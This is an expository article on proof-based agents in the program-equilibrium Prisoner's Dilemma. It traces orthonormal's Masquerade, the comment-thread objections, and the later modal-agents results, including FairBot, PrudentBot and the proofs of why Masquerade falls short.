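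orthonormal first restricted what the players can do. They no longer receive source code, but each can ask an oracle whether PA+i proves that one program cooperates with or defects against another. These programs can be the player itself, its current opponent or any specified mask. Apart from these questions, players can use only loops of limited length. These restrictions stop them from checking whether an opponent's code matches their own. orthonormal wanted to prevent such checks because, following a remark of Yudkowsky's, only an agent's decisions should matter to others, not how it reaches them.

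A program has a regret, in this sense, if its programmer would have liked to add a special rule for the current opponent and no one else. FairBot's programmer, for example, would regret not having added "if the opponent is this CooperateBot, defect". The rule itself is not allowed in the restricted class, but it gives a way to ask whether a different move in this one match would have paid more. orthonormal excluded two kinds of regret:

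- **Punishment by third parties.** Suppose an opponent cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot. A programmer might wish to satisfy it, but that would mean losing to DefectBot. A special rule that affects matches with third parties does not count.
- **Running out of time.** Suppose X cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Y defects if PA proves that its opponent defects, cooperates if PA+1 proves that it cooperates, and otherwise defects. X and Y defect against each other, but would cooperate if X searched PA+1 instead. No special rule is needed, only a stronger search.

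An agent would be optimal if its only regrets against other members of the class were of the second kind. DefectBot and the various FairBots fail this test. Masquerade has many regrets about running out of time, because it takes until PA+3 to work out that it should cooperate with FairBot. At first, orthonormal hoped that these were its only regrets.

StupidBot showed that Masquerade can miss a chance to exploit another program. StupidBot cooperates with a program if PA+4 proves that the program cooperates with the revised FairBot. Masquerade cooperates with FairBot, so StupidBot cooperates with Masquerade, and Masquerade cooperates in return. But a version of Masquerade with the extra rule "defect against StupidBot" would still cooperate with FairBot, so StupidBot would still cooperate with that version, which would get 3 points instead of 2.

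Masquerade misses this because it judges each move by how the opponent responds to a mask that makes that move. The DefectBot mask defects against FairBot as well as StupidBot, so StupidBot defects against it. Neither mask cooperates with FairBot, as Masquerade does, while defecting against StupidBot. A program nearly identical to StupidBot appears as JustBot in the paper by Barasz and colleagues, who show that no agent in their restricted class can exploit it.

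orthonormal wondered whether "playing chicken with your decision process" would fix this. In related designs, an agent that plays chicken does the opposite of any move it can prove it will make, which guarantees that it never finds such a proof. He was not sure that any agent could meet his standard, and expected that none could in games that involve bargaining, where each side can always try to hold out for slightly more.

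Another commenter doubted that the method would generalize at all, because Masquerade only selects among strategies it already has. The commenter's example was rock-paper-scissors without random numbers, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a loss and 2 each for a tie. This is a hard case for orthonormal's approach, which needs a default move that is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing only its own move. In this game, at least one player would gain by switching from any fixed pair of moves.

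### Opponents with other proof systems

A commenter asked what would happen if another Masquerade used ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, instead of PA and its extensions. orthonormal did not know, but he thought both agents would need a series of proof attempts in which each could use its later attempts to answer questions about the other's earlier ones.

The thread then settled an easier case, two original FairBots that use different proof systems. If one uses PA+1 and the other PA+2 or ZFC, they cooperate, because PA+1 can prove that the stronger system contains all of PA+1's theorems. orthonormal then asked about systems that contradict each other, such as PA plus its Gödel sentence and PA plus the negation of that sentence. The Gödel sentence amounts to "PA does not prove this sentence". It is true, but PA can neither prove nor refute it, so PA stays consistent when either the sentence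 or its negation is added, even though the negation is false.

These FairBots cooperate too. PA proves that both systems contain all of PA's theorems, so it can also prove that if PA proves one FairBot cooperates, the other finds that proof in its own system and cooperates. The same holds in the other direction, which completes a Löbian circle inside PA. Both cooperation statements are therefore theorems of PA, and so of the two larger systems, and proving them doesn't require the disputed sentence.

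Masquerade's opponent must work out which mask it selects, which requires ruling out contrary proofs, so shared theorems are not enough. PA+i cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, however large i is, so a PA-based Masquerade would have trouble showing that a ZFC-based one reaches its sanity check set to cooperate. The thread did not resolve that case.

### Oracles, halting and the existence of an optimum

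A later critic questioned the whole setting, finding it odd to forbid agents from running forever but allow them oracles that no computer can implement. The theory also seemed inefficient to the critic, since proof searches take at least exponential time. The critic suggested giving both programs a time limit that is a function, perhaps a polynomial, of the combined length of their code. This would prevent an arms race in computing power, but a program could no longer count on having time to simulate its opponent in full.

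For FairBots, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* later answered the objection about oracles, but not the critic's question about polynomial time.

The critic also asked what payoff a program gets if it never halts. If the guards in the original story wait only a limited time for a prisoner to betray the other, a program that never halts counts as cooperating. The critic argued that an optimally fair program would then simulate its opponent and make the same move. Two copies would simulate each other forever, and so cooperate. But this program would also cooperate with CooperateBot, an outcome orthonormal wanted to avoid. If never halting is instead infinitely bad, a malicious opponent could threaten to run forever, while Masquerade has to halt. This threat cannot arise in orthonormal's restricted class, where every program halts, but it remains possible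 when opponents can have arbitrary source code.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that run their opponents' code. A program can do this safely by cooperating outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying the result. Two such programs almost surely halt and cooperate, without proofs or oracles.

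The critic also proposed a simpler FairBot. If PA+N proved that its opponent halts, this program would run the opponent and copy its move. Otherwise it would defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other. If PA+N proved that both halt, they would run each other forever and the proofs would be false, so there are no such proofs. The original FairBot cooperates with its copy because it acts on a proof without running its opponent.

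Finally, the critic doubted that any agent could be optimal. For any program X, there seems to be an opponent Y against which X would do better with a special rule for Y. Repeatedly adding such rules might give an endless series of programs, each at least as good as the last against every opponent and better against at least one. The critic had not checked this, and noted that some opponents could look for the special rule in X's code and respond to it. orthonormal's restricted class excludes both special rules and code inspection, so the argument does not directly show that the class has no best agent. But StupidBot had already shown that Masquerade is not optimal by orthonormal's standard.

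## What did later proof-based agents keep, and what did they replace?

In 2013 Patrick LaVictoire, who had written the earlier posts as orthonormal, announced on LessWrong a paper he had written with Mihaly Barasz, Marcello Herreshoff and others. He said Masquerade did almost everything he wanted, but cooperated only with some more complicated variants of FairBot, not with the original. The group found nothing better until Barasz and Herreshoff wrote a program that works out the result of a match between two proof-based agents. They then found PrudentBot, which is much shorter than Masquerade and also cooperates with the original FairBot.

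### Modal agents

Barasz and Herreshoff's program evaluates modal agents, a class that includes Masquerade. A modal agent's move depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent's moves, against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. In the definition that Barasz and colleagues give, X is a modal agent if there are simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ and a formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves:

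> X(Z)=C ↔ φ(Z(X)=C, Z(Y₁)=C, …, Z(Yₙ)=C)

Every statement about Z's moves in φ must appear inside a □, so X can respond to a proof that Z cooperates but not to the fact itself. For the original FairBot, φ is □p, where p is "the opponent cooperates with FairBot". φ can also express provability in stronger systems, because PA+1 proves S exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then S".

An agent that consults no simpler agents has rank 0, and every other agent may consult only agents of lower rank. This prevents an infinite regress in which two agents each test their opponents against the other. Masquerade has rank 1 because its masks, DefectBot and the revised FairBot, both have rank 0. Its searches also cover the masks' own moves. This is not part of the definition, but Barasz and colleagues prove that allowing it adds no new agents to the class.

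A match between two modal agents gives a pair of equations. For two original FairBots, these are x ↔ □y and y ↔ □x, where x means "the first cooperates" and y means "the second cooperates". They have only one solution, although mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be solutions without the boxes. One theorem of provability logic guarantees that such equations have a solution, and another guarantees that PA proves any two solutions equivalent. The solution is unique because the earlier stages in the stage method determine each new one. If the agents consult simpler agents, one solves the matches with those agents first.

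It follows that modal agents respond only to behaviour. If PA proves that two programs make the same move against every opponent, a modal agent treats them alike, however different their code. CliqueBot can treat them differently, so it is not a modal agent. In 2012, orthonormal had wanted his restricted class of players to respond only to behaviour too.

### Masquerade against the original FairBot

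LaVictoire stated Masquerade's shortfall without a proof. The rows below come from applying the stage method to the two programs, again with N=5.

| Program and opponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masquerade against the original FairBot | C | D | C | C | C | D |
| Original FairBot against Masquerade | C | C | D | D | D | D |

At stage 1, Masquerade defects against the original FairBot, as it does against the revised one, because the DefectBot mask seems to earn 3 points. From stage 2 on, the original FairBot's search has to cover stage 1, so it finds no proof that Masquerade cooperates. The revised FairBot avoids this problem by moving up to systems that exclude the early stages, but the original searches only for proofs in PA.

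Masquerade keeps cooperating through stage 4. At stage 2, its sanity check covers two stages at which FairBot cooperated. At stages 3 and 4, the check succeeds because the strongest systems on Masquerade's list still count as inconsistent. At stage 5, none of them counts as inconsistent, and Masquerade defects from then on. A larger N would only delay the defection, because it would not change FairBot's row.

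This obstacle stopped the April 2012 version. The repair gave Masquerade a different FairBot to cooperate with, but left the obstacle in place for the original FairBot.

### PrudentBot

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent plays C against PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent plays D against DefectBot": play C
    play D
```

PrudentBot's first test is the same as the original FairBot's and makes it unexploitable for the same reason. The second test separates opponents that would punish defection from those that cooperate regardless. The results against the main opponents take a few steps to derive.

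1. CooperateBot passes the first test but fails the second, because it cooperates with DefectBot and PA+1 does not prove otherwise. So PrudentBot defects against it.
2. The original FairBot and PrudentBot itself both cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA is consistent there is no such proof. PA+1 can therefore prove that both of them defect against DefectBot.
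3. PA can check the proofs in step 2, so PA proves that they exist. It therefore proves that the original FairBot and PrudentBot both pass the second test.
4. Against these two opponents, only the first test remains, which is FairBot's rule. Each side cooperates if PA proves that the other does, and the Löbian circle gives mutual cooperation.

Step 3 is the main improvement on Masquerade. PrudentBot's opponent only has to prove that a certain proof exists, which PA can do by producing it, while Masquerade's opponent has to prove which mask scored best, and therefore also that no proof of a better result exists.

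The second test has to use a stronger system than the first. If both used PA, PrudentBot would not cooperate with its own copy, because PA cannot prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. A co-author explained in the comments that two PrudentBots with different systems cooperate only when each one's DefectBot test uses a system strong enough to prove the consistency of the system in which the other looks for cooperation. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 therefore fails to cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2. The suggested remedy was to look for cooperation in PA but run the DefectBot test in PA+N for some large N.

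PrudentBot and Masquerade do not cooperate with each other. Masquerade passes the DefectBot test at every stage, so PrudentBot treats it exactly as the original FairBot does. The two rows above therefore apply to this match too. The next table gives the final moves, with the left-hand program's move first.

| | DefectBot | CooperateBot | Original FairBot | Revised FairBot | Masquerade | PrudentBot |
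|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original FairBot** | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, D | C, C |
| **Masquerade** | D, D | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | D, D |
| **PrudentBot** | D, D | D, C | C, C | C, C | D, D | C, C |

One fixed test thus replaces Masquerade's search over masks and performs better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A commenter under the announcement proposed searching over *every* decision procedure for one that does well against the opponent. The reply was that Masquerade had started from much the same idea, but that there were two difficulties: the opponent might not treat the agent as it treats the procedure being imitated, and the more procedures an agent considers, the stronger a proof system its opponent needs to predict it.

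But PrudentBot gives up Masquerade's comparison of payoffs. It uses only the moves C and D and a test designed for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Orthonormal had planned to extend Masquerade to other games, where its masks would have included every constant strategy, along with conditional ones that offer an outcome both players prefer to some equilibrium and threaten that equilibrium otherwise. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems and offer no way to solve them. In 2013, LaVictoire still hoped that future work would produce an actual implementation of timeless decision theory, which had been orthonormal's aim in 2012.

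A commenter raised a different objection, about populations of programs that play each other repeatedly and reproduce according to their scores. Among PrudentBots, a mutant FairBot scores as well as everyone else, so FairBots can spread by chance. CooperateBots can then spread among the FairBots, until there are enough of them for DefectBots to survive by exploiting them. CliqueBots resist this drift because they immediately punish every deviation. The objection is fair, but it applies to PrudentBot's stability in a population, not to its play in a single match.

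### Why PrudentBot needs a third party

Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent needs some test like the one that pits every opponent against DefectBot. They show in Theorem 4.10 that if PA proves that an agent of rank 0 cooperates with the original FairBot, PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot.

No rank-0 agent can achieve mutual cooperation with the original FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. A rank-0 agent X has a formula φ with a single input, "the opponent cooperates with X". Against CooperateBot, this input is provably true. The original FairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so mutual cooperation requires such a proof. If PA proves this, it also proves that the proof exists, and therefore that FairBot cooperates. The input is then provably true in both matches, so X makes the same move in both and cooperates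 with CooperateBot too.

The theorem ruled out two alternatives to PrudentBot that a commenter had proposed. One of them defects if it can prove a contradiction, and otherwise cooperates if it can prove that it and its opponent will make the same move. Both proposals have rank 0 and defect against CooperateBot, so the original FairBot defects against them. The commenter replied that FairBot might be at fault. If FairBot's proof system were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone, and defecting against it would be right. FairBot cannot prove that its proof system is consistent, so it defects against agents because of what they would do if that system were inconsistent. This explanation is accurate, but FairBot still defects against both proposed agents.

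OpportunisticBot, from the 2012 thread, appears to be a counterexample to the theorem, since it consults no third party, defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with some FairBots. The theorem doesn't cover it because OpportunisticBot distinguishes short proofs from long ones, while □ means only that a proof of some length exists. However, OpportunisticBot cannot cooperate with a FairBot that searches no further than OpportunisticBot's own first search. This limitation came up again in 2013, when a commenter proposed a similar program.

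### The 2012 thread and the 2013 paper

Several arguments from the comments under Part 3.75 have close counterparts in the paper. orthonormal first justified the Löbian circle there with a derivation of about ten lines, which he credited to Yudkowsky and others. Fallenstein replied with a much shorter proof that applies Löb's theorem once, to "A and B", and the paper uses this shorter proof. The paper also has the thread's example of FairBots with incompatible proof systems. It pairs PA+1 with PA plus the axiom that PA is *inconsistent*, while the 2012 thread paired PA plus its Gödel sentence with PA plus the negation of that sentence. These are the same two systems, because PA proves that its Gödel sentence is equivalent to its own consistency.

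The paper's discussion of optimality also closely resembles orthonormal's, but its results are more general. Its TrollBot, which cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot, is a version of orthonormal's third-party punisher. Barasz and colleagues add that if two modal agents ever behave differently against a modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. No modal agent can therefore do at least as well as every other against all opponents.

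JustBot, the near-copy of StupidBot, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with the original FairBot. The original FairBot uses the same rule, so the two make the same move against every opponent. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because it would have to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, and a modal agent cannot treat the two differently. A program that reads its opponent's source code can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact code and defecting against everything else. The argument about modal agents does not carry over directly to StupidBot, because the revised FairBot's rule differs from StupidBot's.

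WaitFairBot corresponds to SlowFairBot. For a number K, it cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They omit the full proof, but the stage method gives a short one. WaitFairBot acts exactly like DefectBot at every stage up to K, so if K is large enough, the other agent has settled on defection by stage K. From stage K+1 on, WaitFairBot's search has to cover stage K, where the other agent defects, so it never finds a proof of cooperation. Therefore, however many levels Masquerade searches, it fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot when K is large enough.

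A commenter on the 2013 announcement added UnfairBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X *defects* against it. No modal agent can get both the original FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. If PA were inconsistent, every □ statement would be true, and a modal agent would make the same move against everyone. So if PA proved that the agent cooperates with one opponent and defects against another, PA would also prove its own consistency.

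Barasz and colleagues had no useful definition of optimality, but they did not conclude that one is impossible. They considered PrudentBot good enough against the modal agents one might expect to meet, since nobody would enter a TrollBot or a JustBot to win.

It is less certain how much of this came from Masquerade. LaVictoire wrote that the paper grew out of ideas on LessWrong, and he listed the whole 2012 series, including Part 3.75, as further reading. The paper mentions neither Masquerade nor those posts. It credits Slepnev with the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, names work by Gary Drescher and Alex Altair as inspiration, and thanks Wei Dai, Nesov and LessWrong's readers for comments. A 2014 workshop version by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, gives the same credits. Because LaVictoire and Fallenstein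 were involved in both years, TrollBot, JustBot and WaitFairBot probably descend from the 2012 examples, but neither version says so. LaVictoire mentions that the evaluating program helped with PrudentBot, but does not say that he derived PrudentBot from Masquerade.

### Later work

Programs that simulate their opponents by running their code are now an alternative to proof-based agents, and the two kinds can cooperate. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved this for the original FairBot and a simulating program that occasionally cooperates without running its opponent's code. PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with that program, because the program occasionally cooperates even with DefectBot. At the AAAI conference in 2025, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer characterised the equilibria that a broader class of simulating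 programs can reach. They also showed that without a shared source of randomness, such programs cannot reach all the equilibria available to programs that compare source code. In February 2026 Oesterheld told Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that the field still had no formal definition of the robustness that both kinds of program are meant to have.
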